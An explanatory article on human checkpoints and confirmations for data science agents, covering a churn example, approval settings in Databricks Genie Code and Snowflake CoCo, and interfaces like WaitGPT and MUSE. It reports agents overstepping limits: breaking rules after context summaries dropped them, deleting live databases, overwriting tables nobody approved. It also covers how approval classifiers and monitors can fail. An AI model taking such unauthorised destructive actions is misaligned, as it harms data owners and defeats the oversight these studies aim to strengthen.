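# Human Checkpoints and Confirmations in Autonomous Data Science Agents

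## Data science agents, checkpoints and confirmations

A data science agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that plans and carries out data work by writing and running code. A user gives it data and a goal in plain language. The agent then explores and prepares the data, trains a predictive model and reports conclusions, with little human help. It works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one question about a spreadsheet. It runs code, reads the output and chooses the next step, often changing the data as it goes.

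Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, write this loop as a sequence:

(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

Each *a* is an action, such as a database query. Each *o* is what the agent gets back, and each *D* is the state of the data afterwards. *R* is the final product, such as a chart, a report or a trained model. Because *o* shows only part of *D*, an agent can damage a column without *o* revealing it.

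Common advice for running data science agents is to have people review the work at set stages and to require a person's approval before the agent does something like deleting data. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a survey of 45 systems, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) write that human feedback improves transparency and reliability, and that confirmation before retraining or deletion reduces risk.

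### A churn project, stage by stage

Predicting churn, the loss of customers, is a standard business use of data science. In *The AI Data Scientist*, Akimov, Nwadike and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on a public data set of 10,000 bank customers, with columns including tenure, credit score, account balance and number of products. They report that the agent went from raw data to retention advice in 30 minutes. Rahman and colleagues divide data science into six stages, and the churn run fits the first five well.

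**Data acquisition.** Someone has to turn "we are losing customers" into a question that data can answer, then find the data. In the published run, the data file already existed, so the agent only cleaned it, filling in missing values and looking for outliers. At a real bank, the agent would probably also pull records from live databases.

During exploration, the agent proposed dozens of hypotheses about which customers leave and wrote code to test them. The hypotheses it accepted included that customers with fewer than two products leave more often and that active members are 30 percent less likely to leave than inactive ones.

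**Feature engineering.** A feature is an input column for the model, often computed from other columns. The agent built more than 200 features, including one that combined a customer's tenure with the rank of their balance. It also turned each accepted hypothesis into a yes/no column.

**Model building.** The agent trained several decision-tree models and combined them. The combined model classified 86.7 percent of customers correctly, about 1.3 percentage points better than strong notebooks written by hand.

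The system's last component, interpretation, turns findings into advice. For example, it might suggest offering customers with few products a bundle of incentives to take up another.

**Deployment and monitoring.** The published run ended with the advice. To use the model, a bank would next connect the model to its systems, score customers regularly and watch for drift, which occurs when customers no longer behave as they did in the training data. Rahman and colleagues describe the usual precautions through the example of a retail forecasting agent: releasing the model on a small share of transactions first, going back to the old version if accuracy drops, and retraining when patterns change with the seasons.

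### Where each safeguard falls

A *checkpoint* is a set point in the workflow where a person can inspect, correct or redirect the agent's work before it continues. A *confirmation* is a person's decision to approve or reject one specific action, which the agent may carry out only if it is approved. Confirmations are meant for *sensitive actions*, which are hard to undo or affect others, such as deleting data, overwriting a table or replacing a model in use.

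IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives a longer list of what should need approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible steps such as sending a message, behaviour unusual for the agent, and anything the user has chosen to reserve for approval. IMDA calls these approval points "checkpoints" too. The two are worth keeping apart, as the churn project shows.

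| Stage | What a person could examine at a checkpoint | What would call for a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Whether "churned" in the data means what the bank means by it | Overwriting the customer table with the cleaned version |
| Exploration | Whether the tests support the findings as worded | Opening a database outside the project |
| Feature engineering | Whether the bank would know each feature's value before the customer leaves | Writing new columns to a table that other teams use |
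| Model building | Whether the test data stayed separate from the training data | Deleting old models to free up storage |
| Interpretation | Whether the report presents a correlation as a cause | Sending offers to customers |
| Deployment and monitoring | Whether accuracy has dropped, and for which customers | Retraining the model or replacing the one in use |

A checkpoint might catch two problems in the published run. One of its hypotheses was that customers with fewer than two products have a 25 percent higher exit rate. The code that Akimov and colleagues print for it runs a chi-squared test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, and accepts the hypothesis if p is below 0.05. The code never calculates the 25 percent, so it could have accepted the hypothesis even if the true gap had been 200 percent, or if customers with more products had left at the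 higher rate. Running dozens of tests at that threshold is also a problem, because about one in twenty hypotheses with no real effect behind them will pass by chance. A statistician reading the code would probably spot both problems in a few minutes, but a manager reading only the recommendation would be unlikely to.

It is also possible to mistake a correlation for a cause when interpreting results. Even if customers with one product do leave more often, selling them a second one may not keep them. Perhaps people who already like the bank buy more from it. *CARRE* (2026), a study of AI-generated advice on churn, uses the label "payment friction" for customers who pay by electronic check, but notes that the label does not establish that the payment method causes anyone to leave.

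A confirmation step would not have stopped any of this, because running a badly chosen test on a copy of the data harms nobody and so isn't a sensitive action that needs approval. The result is a *silent error*, a wrong answer delivered without a crash or a warning. Checking only the final answer may not be enough either. Rahman and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct result while corrupting the data it worked on, for instance by editing a table in place.

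Conversely, an agent can build an excellent churn model and then overwrite last year's customer records to save it. The analysis would pass any review, and all the harm would come from an action nobody agreed to, as when agents have deleted live databases. So the person at a checkpoint judges whether the analysis is right, while the person giving a confirmation decides whether an action should happen, and a good answer to one question tells you little about the other.

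Checkpoints and confirmations also differ in how often they should come up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by an agent to run a program or use another system, and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and a language model classified them, so I would not apply the exact figure to data science. Still, it suggests that sensitive actions are a small part of what agents do. Questionable analytical choices, however, can turn up at any step.

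### Telling the agent to ask, and making it ask

The simplest way to get a confirmation is to write "ask before deleting anything" in the agent's instructions. The model then has to remember the rule, recognise that it applies, and follow it.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they lose their rules partway through a job. Language models can take in only so much text at once, so on long jobs the surrounding software replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary. The researchers gave five models simulated office and technical tasks in which a forbidden action was available but a permitted route also worked. In ten kinds of task, under pressure to finish, the agents broke no rules in 250 runs when the original rules were in view. When a summary kept the goal but left out the rules, they broke rules in 62 percent of runs. In four of those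 kinds of task, the rate was 87 percent when the summary left out the rules and zero when it kept them.

Those four tasks had nothing to do with data science, and the researchers chose them because violations there were common. In two tasks closer to data work, each run 25 times, the violation rates were 28 percent (permanently purging records) and 68 percent (switching a database copy into the main one). The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the experiment shows what can happen when a summary drops a rule, but not how often ordinary summaries do so. In a separate set of six tasks, agents with the rules in view still broke them in 9.3 percent of the runs that offered a forbidden action.

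Instructions can also produce the wrong number of questions. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave a research agent a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged it to seek feedback. Over ten full research tasks, it asked once. When told to ask before every action, it asked 92 times, and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. An automatic "carry on" message answered every question, so the drop reflects the harm from interruptions without any benefit from human advice. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind today's best, and newer models may be better at judging when to ask.

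An *enforced confirmation* takes the matter out of the model's hands: software outside the model imposes it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely used agent toolkit, describes most of the mechanism. Suppose the churn agent wants to replace the bank's current model:

1. The agent proposes a call, naming the tool and the details: replace model 3 with model 4.
2. The software checks the call against a policy. If the policy lists it, the software holds the call and saves the state of the run, so that work can resume later.
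3. A person sees the request. IMDA recommends keeping it short and making the risk clear, since few people will dig through a long log.
4. The person decides. In LangChain's version they can approve the call, edit it first, or reject it, in which case it never runs and the agent receives the reason. For tools that put a question to the user, they can simply reply.
5. The call runs or does not, and the system logs the proposal, the decision, who made it and when. If the person edited the call, the log needs both versions.

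*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations built on the n8n platform, argues that an approval design should cover timeouts and missing replies as well as approvals and refusals. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the approval system fails or the supervisor can't be reached. That seems clearly right for a churn model, because the old model can usually run for another day.

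Checkpoints are especially hard to enforce in data science because agents act mostly by running code, and a script that otherwise draws charts may include a deletion. A policy that holds only calls to a "delete" tool for approval will miss that deletion, while one that holds every script will interrupt people constantly. It is better to give the agent's scripts read-only access to the bank's data, in line with IMDA's preference for limits built into the system. Any change then has to go through a separate tool, whose calls the software can hold.

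### What would count as an improvement

Advocates of human review say it has several benefits, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Three outcomes matter here.

*Transparency* is how well a person can see and understand what the agent did and why. An evaluator can measure it directly by planting a known mistake in the churn analysis, such as a feature that gives away the answer, and counting how many reviewers find it with and without a checkpoint. Asking reviewers whether the system *felt* transparent measures only their impression, which a fluent explanation can improve even if it is false. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe why it acted.

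*Auditability* is whether a third party can check the work later. It depends on an *audit trail*, which is a record of what the agent did, on what data, and who approved it. Auditability can be measured by giving the trail to someone who was not involved and seeing whether they can reproduce the churn model and name the person who approved its release. The existence of a log is only weak evidence that the work can be audited. Akimov and colleagues designed their agent so that each feature traces back to the hypothesis behind it, which should help an auditor, but they evaluated things like accuracy and cost, and no auditor tried to use the records.

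*Decision safety* is whether fewer harmful actions take effect and fewer people act on wrong conclusions. Ying and colleagues offer a good model for measuring harmful actions. They counted a violation only when an unauthorised action changed the simulated environment, regardless of what the agent said it intended, and did not count attempts that the system blocked. The *unsafe approval rate* is useful where people approve actions. It is the share of requests that break the user's stated limits but that people approve anyway. Either figure needs to be reported with a count of useful work lost, because a system could prevent all harmful actions by blocking everything the agent tries to do.

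Organisations will often have to settle for easier measures. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. They may also indicate a good agent and simple requests. Nobody can tell the difference without knowing which requests reviewers should have rejected, so I would treat these numbers only as a reason to look closer.

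Emami and colleagues note that human-AI teams rarely do better than the stronger of the two working alone, so adding a human reviewer may not help. A reviewer who approves a flawed churn model without scrutiny, for example, adds little. Rahman and colleagues cite two systems, AgentPoirot and DatawiseAgent, as showing that user intervention can improve auditability and decision safety, but their own table lists "None" under trust and safety for both, which weakens their support for the claim. Settling the matter would require comparing the same agent on the same work with and without a checkpoint or confirmation step, to see whether people find more errors, reconstruct more decisions and stop more harmful actions, or only feel more in control.

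## What existing agents and products provide

Rahman and colleagues published their survey in October 2025. They searched journals, AI conferences, preprints and Google Scholar for work from 2023 to 2025 and found 587 papers after removing duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts left about 200, and reading those in full left 45 separate systems.

To qualify, a system had to rely mainly on a language model for its reasoning, work with structured data or code, and support at least one stage of data science. It also had to plan and use tools over several steps, or at least generate and run analyses from structured prompts. The researchers excluded purely conceptual papers and interface prototypes without a working system behind them. Their sample represents published research systems well but is a poor guide to the products companies buy.

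They recorded which stages each system covers and five design features, including how it plans, which tools it uses and what it provides for trust and safety. The trust and safety entry is only a short phrase, such as "Human-in-loop" or "LLM validators". They do not report having two people label each system independently, a common check on judgements like these.

### How many research systems have safeguards

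The survey's headline finding is that over 90 percent of the 45 systems lack explicit trust and safety mechanisms, which would mean at most four have any. But the survey's table lists "None" for only 24 systems (53 percent), including one with unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code. The table lists something for the other 21.

The gap probably comes from what counts as a mechanism. Some of the 21 entries are weak: "Explanations", "Self evaluation" and, for one web agent, "Browser environment". Elsewhere in the survey, Rahman and colleagues apply the 90 percent figure only to mechanisms for security, privacy and compliance. That narrower reading may be correct, but the table doesn't show which systems have such mechanisms. It is safer to conclude that about half the systems had no safeguard, and that few of the others had one that could stop a harmful action.

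Human involvement is rarer, appearing in seven entries: five list a human in the loop, one lists manual review, and one describes output that the user can verify. No entry mentions approval before deleting data or retraining a model. Four of the 45 systems fall outside the data science stages, including AgentSafe and LLM-MAS, two of the few with dedicated safety features.

The table lists 38 systems as covering exploration but only one, DS-Agent, as reaching deployment, although the text also describes AutoML-Agent as producing models ready to deploy. None of the 45 systems retrained a model as new data arrived. So researchers using these systems had almost no chance to see whether a confirmation before retraining or release helps.

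### The evidence behind the survey's claim

In one short paragraph, Rahman and colleagues call for human feedback, particularly during exploration, feature selection and interpretation, and expect it to help most when work is ambiguous or the stakes are high. They cite a benchmark of data science agents in support and offer AgentPoirot and DatawiseAgent as demonstrations. They cite no separate source for the benefit of confirmations.

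**AgentPoirot.** Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, introduced this agent together with a benchmark of 100 business data sets. Each data set has 500 synthetic rows modelled on records from ServiceNow, a company that sells software for managing business operations. Expert annotators planted findings in the data, 475 in total. In one data set, for example, the time needed to resolve incidents rises steadily. The agent's job is to discover the planted findings, which it attempts as follows:

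1. It summarises the columns, including their types, ranges and most common values.
2. From this summary and a stated goal, it generates three broad questions.
3. It writes and runs code to answer each question, then interprets the output.
4. It pursues four follow-up questions for each broad question. A prompt to the language model selects which ones to pursue.
5. It summarises the resulting 15 findings.

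The agent never waits for a person, and no one intervenes in its work. For the research, annotators prepared the data and the goals, and 20 volunteers with basic data science skills rated the quality of the data sets at an average of 4 out of 5.

The closest thing to a test of human input concerned the goal. Sahu and colleagues replaced the annotators' specific goals with a generic request to find interesting trends. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the average score for individual findings fell from 0.60 to 0.40, and the other three models they tried showed similar drops. (Rahman and colleagues describe these figures as the share of findings recovered, but they are average ratings of how closely the agent's findings matched the planted ones.)

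This is decent evidence for setting the goal carefully before the agent starts, but not for a checkpoint, because nobody looked at the agent's work and changed its direction. The annotators also knew what they had planted. One goal was to analyse an imbalance in how incidents were distributed across categories, which gives away a good part of the answer. A bank manager who doesn't yet know why customers leave would presumably give the agent less help.

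The scoring method creates a further difficulty. For individual findings, it is:

score = (1 / |G|) × Σ max M(g, a)

Here *G* is the set of planted findings. For each planted finding *g*, a language model rates its match, *M*, with every finding *a* that the agent reported, and only the best match counts toward the sum. If the agent reports one planted finding correctly along with 14 false ones, a reviewer could strike out all 14 without changing the score. A separate score for the overall summary might reflect the improvement, but anyone who wants to test checkpoints on this benchmark should add a penalty for false findings.

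Sahu and colleagues checked for false findings once, by varying the strength of the planted trend in a single data set. The agent did not report a rise when the trend was flat or falling. This result is encouraging, but the check covers only one kind of mistake.

*DatawiseAgent* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that works in a computational notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The user can supply data, set tasks and give feedback in the text cells. The user can therefore intervene, an option AgentPoirot does not offer.

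However, the workflow does not stop for feedback during a task. The agent moves between planning, writing and running code, debugging, and cleaning up after debugging. At the end of each subtask, the language model decides whether to move on, go back and try another approach, or declare the task finished, which is much the same choice a person would face at a checkpoint. In the published algorithm, the agent returns to waiting for a new instruction only when it considers the task complete.

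You et al. evaluated the agent in automated runs on 258 data analysis problems, 100 charting tasks and 74 modelling competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On the modelling tasks, with GPT-4o mini, the success rate fell from 98.6 to 77.0 percent without planning and to 87.8 percent without debugging. They did not compare runs with and without user feedback, so the results do not show what feedback adds.

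On the charting tasks, the agent could get feedback from another model through a tool based on GPT-4o mini, which looked at the agent's charts and judged whether they met the request. The tool raised the average score from 61.2 to 64.3 out of 100 when the agent ran on GPT-4o, and from 56.6 to 61.9 when it ran on Qwen2.5, a model with downloadable weights. So an outside check on a draft can help. This comparison doesn't measure whether a person would do better than the tool, or how much time that would take.

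After fixing an error, the agent reviews its debugging steps and replaces them with clean code, which could make auditing harder. The cleanup keeps old mistakes from affecting the agent's later work and makes the notebook easier to read, but an auditor may need to know that the agent tried four versions of the churn model before one worked. The agent writes notes about some failures, such as when it abandons an approach, but these are a poor substitute for the original steps. An organisation using this design should save the full history somewhere the agent can't edit.

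Neither paper measured a human intervention, so neither supports the claim that Rahman and colleagues cite it for. The claim may still be true, and their table includes systems better suited to testing it, such as WaitGPT, which lets a user monitor and steer an analysis as it runs.

### Approval settings in Genie Code

Commercial products offer confirmations, but users can often turn them off and may have to turn them on. Genie Code is an agent built into Databricks, a platform where companies store and analyse data. According to its user guide, *Navigate Genie Code*, the agent needs approval to use a tool, for example to run code, edit a notebook or query a table. Either the user or an AI classifier gives approval. The classifier compares each proposed action with what the user asked for.

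A user who approves actions personally sees a prompt with two choices, Allow and Skip. The same prompt offers four settings for later requests:

- **Ask every time** keeps the prompts.
- **Allow in current chat** lets the agent use that tool for the rest of the chat without asking.
- **Always allow** extends this to every chat.
- **Auto-approve** hands decisions to the classifier for the rest of the chat.

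Databricks recommends auto-approve and makes it the default for new users. Its product overview, *Genie Code*, describes the same default. New users who keep this default therefore get an automated check on each action, which is not a confirmation in the sense used here because no person decides.

The product also has something like a checkpoint. Databricks says that in data science work, the user may see a prompt between steps to review what the agent has done. They can select Continue, or Reject to make it try something else. A Stop button halts the agent while it is working. The version that builds dashboards asks clarifying questions about complex tasks and, according to Databricks, requests approval before creating or changing anything on the dashboard. It too has an "Always allow" option.

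Microsoft, which offers Databricks on its Azure cloud, says that Genie Code works with the user to approve plans and confirm next steps, and uses tools with the user's approval. Whether a person approves every action depends on the setting in use. An organisation should check that setting directly, because Microsoft's description alone could suggest that every action is approved.

### What the classifier allows

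The classifier is mainly meant to prevent *overreach*, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for. Suppose a bank analyst owns the customer table and asks Genie Code to build a churn model from it, with auto-approve on. The table below applies Databricks' written rules to actions the agent might propose. The results are predictions, and the product itself was not tested.

| Proposed action | Likely result | Reason |
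|---|---|---|
| Reading the customer table | Runs | The classifier allows read-only queries |
| Overwriting the customer table with a cleaned version | Unclear | It allows writes to tables the user owns, but blocks operations more destructive than the request implies |
| Running a retraining job the analyst has already mentioned | Runs | It allows jobs the user has referenced |
| Deleting a table of old predictions the analyst never mentioned | Blocked | It blocks destructive changes to data the user did not identify |
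| Replacing the model in use | Blocked | It blocks production deployments that go beyond the request |
| Sending customer records to an outside email service | Blocked | It blocks unrequested calls that send data to third parties |

These rules seem sensible and would prevent several of the worst outcomes in the churn project. The unclear case is worrying because an agent might treat overwriting a customer table as routine cleaning. A person would probably notice the problem if the prompt included a plain warning that the original records would disappear.

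The classifier also does not catch the user's own mistakes. If the analyst asks Genie Code to drop a table by name, Genie Code will drop it, because Databricks does not want the classifier to hold back an action merely for being destructive. That makes sense if the analyst named the right table. But if they confused last year's table with a test copy, a confirmation showing the table's size and when it was last used could prevent the loss.

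Databricks calls auto-approve "a productivity feature, not a security boundary" and warns that the classifier may approve unsafe actions or block safe ones. It advises keeping the feature off for production data, sensitive workspaces and shared resources. This advice fits poorly with making auto-approve the default, because much of a real company's data falls into those categories and new users may not know about the warning. The user guide gives no error rate for the classifier, so a company would have to run its own tests to estimate how often it fails.

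When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and adapts, for instance by retrying with a narrower scope. This saves the user an interruption but could hide useful information. An analyst who knew the agent had tried to delete an unrelated table would have good reason to check the rest of its work. It would be better to let the agent continue and still tell the user about the blocked attempt.

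Even if the classifier makes a mistake, Genie Code can access only the data that the user has permission to access and perform only the operations that the user may perform. This limit does not protect tables that the user is allowed to delete.

### How Snowflake differs

Snowflake, a competing data platform, keeps people more involved by default. Its *Permission modes* describes three modes for its agent, CoCo. In the default mode, which Snowflake recommends for everyday use, CoCo asks before using tools in ways that could have side effects. An automatic mode, still in preview, runs routine actions without asking and checks with the user only about actions that look risky or don't match the user's intent. A third mode approves everything, and Snowflake advises using it sparingly and only in trusted contexts.

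When an action looks suspicious, Genie Code's automatic mode blocks it and the agent looks for another way, while CoCo's leaves the decision to the user. CoCo's approach seems better for actions that are risky but may be legitimate, such as overwriting a table, since the user often has information that the software lacks. Genie Code's is safer when nobody is paying attention, which could happen often because Genie Code lets users schedule tasks and run several chats in the background.

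CoCo and Genie Code both let an approval last longer than one action. In CoCo, approving a tool once typically covers the rest of the chat, and the user can make the approval permanent. Genie Code offers both extensions as options. These shortcuts reduce the number of prompts, which may reduce approval fatigue, the decline in attention caused by too many prompts. But they also broaden what the user approves. An analyst who sees a harmless charting script and chooses "Allow in current chat" has approved the tool that runs code, so later scripts in that chat can run without the analyst seeing them first.

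Lasting approvals would be safer for data science if they were attached to narrower permissions, such as reading a particular table or writing to a scratch folder. Snowflake takes a small step toward this by keeping separate approval settings for tools, edits and web addresses.

CoCo's mode also applies to the whole computer, so changing it in one chat changes it for every chat in every project. Someone who turns off all prompts for a harmless experiment with public data also turns them off for a project that uses live customer records, and may not realise it. A separate setting for each project would avoid this.

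### What the products record

An audit trail needs to be a record that the person under review can't alter, and approval settings alone don't produce one. Databricks' Genie Code keeps a searchable chat history that users can share with colleagues on a view-only basis, and a reviewer could use it to follow how an analysis developed. However, users can also delete a chat, or edit an earlier message and regenerate what came after it. These features help analysts explore ideas, but they make the history unsuitable as an audit trail.

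The user guide does not describe a log showing who approved each action or whether a person or the classifier made the decision. If Genie Code overwrote the customer table, the bank would want to know whether an analyst had clicked Allow, had chosen "Always allow" three months earlier, or had never seen a prompt. Databricks may record this elsewhere on its platform, and a company should find out before it relies on Genie Code for work that regulators might examine.

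### Other ways to involve a person

General agent platforms offer some options that these data products lack or use less. OpenAI set three levels of oversight for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

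Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers user confirmation, which is a yes or no, and return of control, which lets the person change the details or add information before the action goes ahead, much like the editing option in LangChain's toolkit.

Return of control suits data science because many sensitive actions have settings that are easy to get wrong. Suppose the churn agent proposes retraining on all records since 2015, but the bank changed its definition of an active customer in 2022. A person who can only approve or reject has to reject the request and hope that the agent corrects the start date. With return of control, they can change the date themselves. The request should go to someone who knows the data well enough to understand the settings.

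Active supervision is harder to transfer to data work. Watching an agent write an email takes a minute or two, and a mistake is visible on the screen. Data tasks can take much longer. You et al. allowed up to an hour for each modelling task. A supervisor watching code scroll past would probably miss a feature that reveals the value being predicted. It would be better to review the finished code and results at a checkpoint, with time to think.

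Refusal is useful for the few actions an agent should never take, such as deleting the only copy of the raw data. Operator's refusals depended partly on the agent recognising a dangerous task, so database permissions are again the more reliable way to enforce the rule. Because Genie Code works within the user's own permissions, a bank that wants this protection would probably have to remove the analyst's right to delete the raw data as well, though this would matter little to most analysts.

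## Intervening while the agent explores data and builds a model

In 2024, most people who used AI for data analysis typed a request into a chat window, waited for code and results, and typed a correction if something looked wrong. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would do better if they could correct the AI's assumptions before it turned them into code.

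The researchers began by watching 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a notebook plugin. About a third of the 301 prompts were attempts to steer the AI, including 36 that corrected an assumption it had made. The average reply contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. Participants often lost track of the conversation and struggled to find and fix the assumptions that had accumulated in it. Some asked for an undo button.

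### Editing assumptions, plans and code

The researchers then built three versions of a data analysis assistant, all running on GPT-4 Turbo, a model far behind today's.

| Version | How the work proceeds | What the user can edit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | The AI lists its assumptions, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task | Only the prompts |
| Stepwise | The AI handles one subgoal at a time and waits for the user at each | The assumptions and planned actions for that subgoal, then its code |
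| Phasewise | The AI handles the whole task in three phases and waits after each | Assumptions about each column and the output, then the plan, then the code |

Only the stepwise and phasewise versions have checkpoints. Suppose the churn agent assumes customer tenure is in months when the bank records it in years. In the phasewise version, an analyst could correct this at the start, in a list of assumptions about the tenure column. In the stepwise version, the assumption would come up when the AI reached the subgoal that used tenure. Both versions also have a side panel where users can ask about the code or query the data without disturbing the main task.

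Eighteen people who could program in Python and regularly analysed data took part in the experiment. Each person used all three versions, with two tasks on each and 15 minutes per task. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI would get them wrong without help, and confirmed this by running each task ten times on every version. One task asked for the most popular Korean dramas with only one genre. Without help, the AI treated "Unknown" as a genre and overlooked some extreme outliers in the vote counts.

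Participants announced when they thought they had the right answer. If they were wrong, the researcher pointed out a remaining problem, and they carried on.

### Feeling in control and catching errors

Participants eventually solved 101 of the 108 tasks. They failed one task with the conversational version, two with the phasewise version and four with the stepwise version, which is too few failures to compare the versions. The hints raised the success rate above what it would be in practice, since an analyst at a bank doesn't have someone nearby who already knows the answer.

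A more informative measure is how often participants declared a task finished when the answer was still wrong. This happened 13 times with the conversational version, 10 with the phasewise and 8 with the stepwise. The order favours checkpoints, but differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Completion times did not differ significantly either. A larger study might still find a benefit, and a drop from 13 to 8 would be well worthwhile if it were real.

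Participants felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise versions and found it easier to check the results and to intervene when something went wrong. But they did not report that steering was easier overall or that they had been more successful. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that these are perceptions and that future work should measure actual control.

The interviews suggest the feeling had some basis. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Another noticed the "Unknown" genre in the phasewise version's column statistics and corrected the assumption at once. The checkpoint caught this error probably because the interface showed the evidence beside the assumption it contradicted.

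The checkpoints also had drawbacks. Participants found the phasewise version overwhelming compared with plain chat, and several disliked not knowing what the stepwise version would do next. More seriously, changing an early assumption made the AI regenerate everything after it, which discarded later edits from the current version. Some participants therefore avoided correcting early assumptions. An analyst who discovers during modelling that the agent has misdefined "churned" would have the same reason to leave the mistake alone, even though it affects every later result.

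Many participants wanted to see a result before correcting anything. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the AI could first attempt the whole task and then offer users many places to step in. This seems sensible for work on a copy of the data, where a bad first attempt wastes little more than computing time, but it would be a poor approach for an agent that can change live tables.

### Making a running analysis readable

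People can only correct an agent's work if they look at it. For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people about analysing data with ChatGPT, which hid its code by default. Seven rarely opened the code while ChatGPT was writing it. Six inspected it afterwards, when an early mistake could already have spoiled the rest of the analysis.

Their system draws the code as a diagram while the AI writes it. Each operation, such as filtering a table or merging two, gets its own box. Small icons show the size of the table before and after the operation. The user can change the settings in a box and run it again. In the churn project, merging the customer table with recent transactions could silently drop every customer who had made none, including many who were about to leave. An analyst might notice the table shrinking without reading any code. Bai, Huang and Li take a similar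 approach in BobFlow, where the user and the agent work on a diagram of the data's path instead of a script.

A diagram like this suits a short analysis, but an agent that builds a model may write many scripts. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, use a second AI system to summarise the agent's work by stage. The agent in their study works through seven stages, from understanding the data to writing a final report, and prints a marker when it finishes each one. MUSE cuts the log at these markers, and a language model rewrites each piece at five levels of detail:

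1. The name of the stage, such as "Data Cleaning".
2. A summary of what the agent accomplished.
3. An ordered list of the sub-steps.
4. The detailed actions, including files, commands and settings.
5. The underlying code, commands and output.

The user moves between levels with a slider. A manager could stay at level 2, while a statistician who doubts a cleaning step could go down to the code.

When a stage ends, MUSE also has a language model check the log, code and report against a list of 20 warning types. Thirteen concern data handling, such as overwriting the raw file or merging tables without checking for lost records. The other seven concern the agent's conduct, such as departing from its plan. MUSE instructs the model to raise a warning only when it has concrete evidence.

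Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a sales manager who is forecasting demand. The agent deletes every row with a missing value, which can remove the early sales history of each product. A warning appears on the feature engineering stage, and the manager proceeds as follows:

1. He asks why the warning appeared, and MUSE explains the problem and links to the relevant line of code.
2. He clicks Revise, and MUSE suggests three repairs.
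3. He chooses to keep rows with a partial history.
4. MUSE combines his choice with the details of the warning and sends the agent an instruction.
5. The agent redoes that stage and everything after it, overwriting files that are now out of date.

The manager does not have to write a prompt or find the right place in the log. But overwriting the old files makes it harder to compare the two versions. Kazemitabaar's system handled this better because it usually kept the pre-edit version on a separate tab.

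MUSE does not pause the agent when it finds a problem. In this example, the agent had already moved on to modelling by the time the warning appeared. A person can intervene at any time, but MUSE has no checkpoint in the sense used here, so if nobody is watching, the run can finish before anyone reads the warnings. A bank could have the software hold the next stage until someone responds, at least for the more serious types of warning.

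### What the warnings changed

Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people from fields including computer science, finance and botany. Five used an interface that showed the agent's raw logs, five used one that showed layered summaries with warnings, and five used MUSE.

Chen et al. modelled the second interface on *DiLLS* (2026), a tool that helps developers find out why a team of AI agents failed. It divides the agents' work into an overall activity, the actions within it and the individual operations. They added MUSE's warnings to their version but left out the buttons for acting on them, so users had to make repairs themselves or explain them to the agent. The comparison is a fair test of those buttons and MUSE's other additions, but it provides little evidence about the original tool.

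Each participant had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of six based on Kaggle data, such as predicting churn at a telecoms company. Everyone did one task with Claude Opus 4.6 and the other with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, without knowing which was which. A task counted as solved only if the code ran and the researchers found no mistakes in the data preparation, features, choice of model, training or evaluation.

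| | Raw logs | DiLLS-style summaries with warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Tasks solved by novices | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence in the result (out of 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

MUSE did not improve success over the simpler interface, and the two-minute time difference between them was not significant (p = 0.88). MUSE was significantly faster than raw logs.

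The gap between 50 and 90 percent is based on very few people. The six experts solved all 12 of their tasks, whichever interface they used. The whole difference came from the novices, only three of whom used raw logs. Chen et al. report no significance test for success. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for MUSE against raw logs. Combining the two warning interfaces lowers it to about 0.03, but this treats each person's two tasks as independent, which they were not. Novices probably benefit from something better than raw logs, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

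The study also can't show whether the summaries or the warnings helped, because the two better interfaces had both. A fourth group with summaries but no warnings would have separated their effects.

All seven failures lasted the full 30 minutes, so the better interfaces seem mainly to have helped novices finish in time. Companies have more reason to worry about an analyst who finishes quickly and accepts a flawed model, which nobody did in this study.

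Participants using MUSE fixed significantly more warnings but solved no more tasks. Many of the warnings probably had little effect on whether a model was sound. Of all the warnings, 56 percent were about "unverified schema assumptions", meaning the code used a column or other part of the table's structure without first checking that it was there. A missing column will usually crash the script, and the agent can then fix the problem. It is more dangerous when a column exists but means something different from what the agent assumed, because the script won't crash.

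Another 16 percent of warnings were for failing to inspect missing data, and 12 percent were for testing the model on a single split of the data into training and test sets. Repeating the test on several splits gives a more reliable estimate. However, the researchers had told the agent to use a single split to save time, so MUSE was flagging their own choice. Participants acted most consistently on warnings about validation methods such as this one, requesting revisions seven times.

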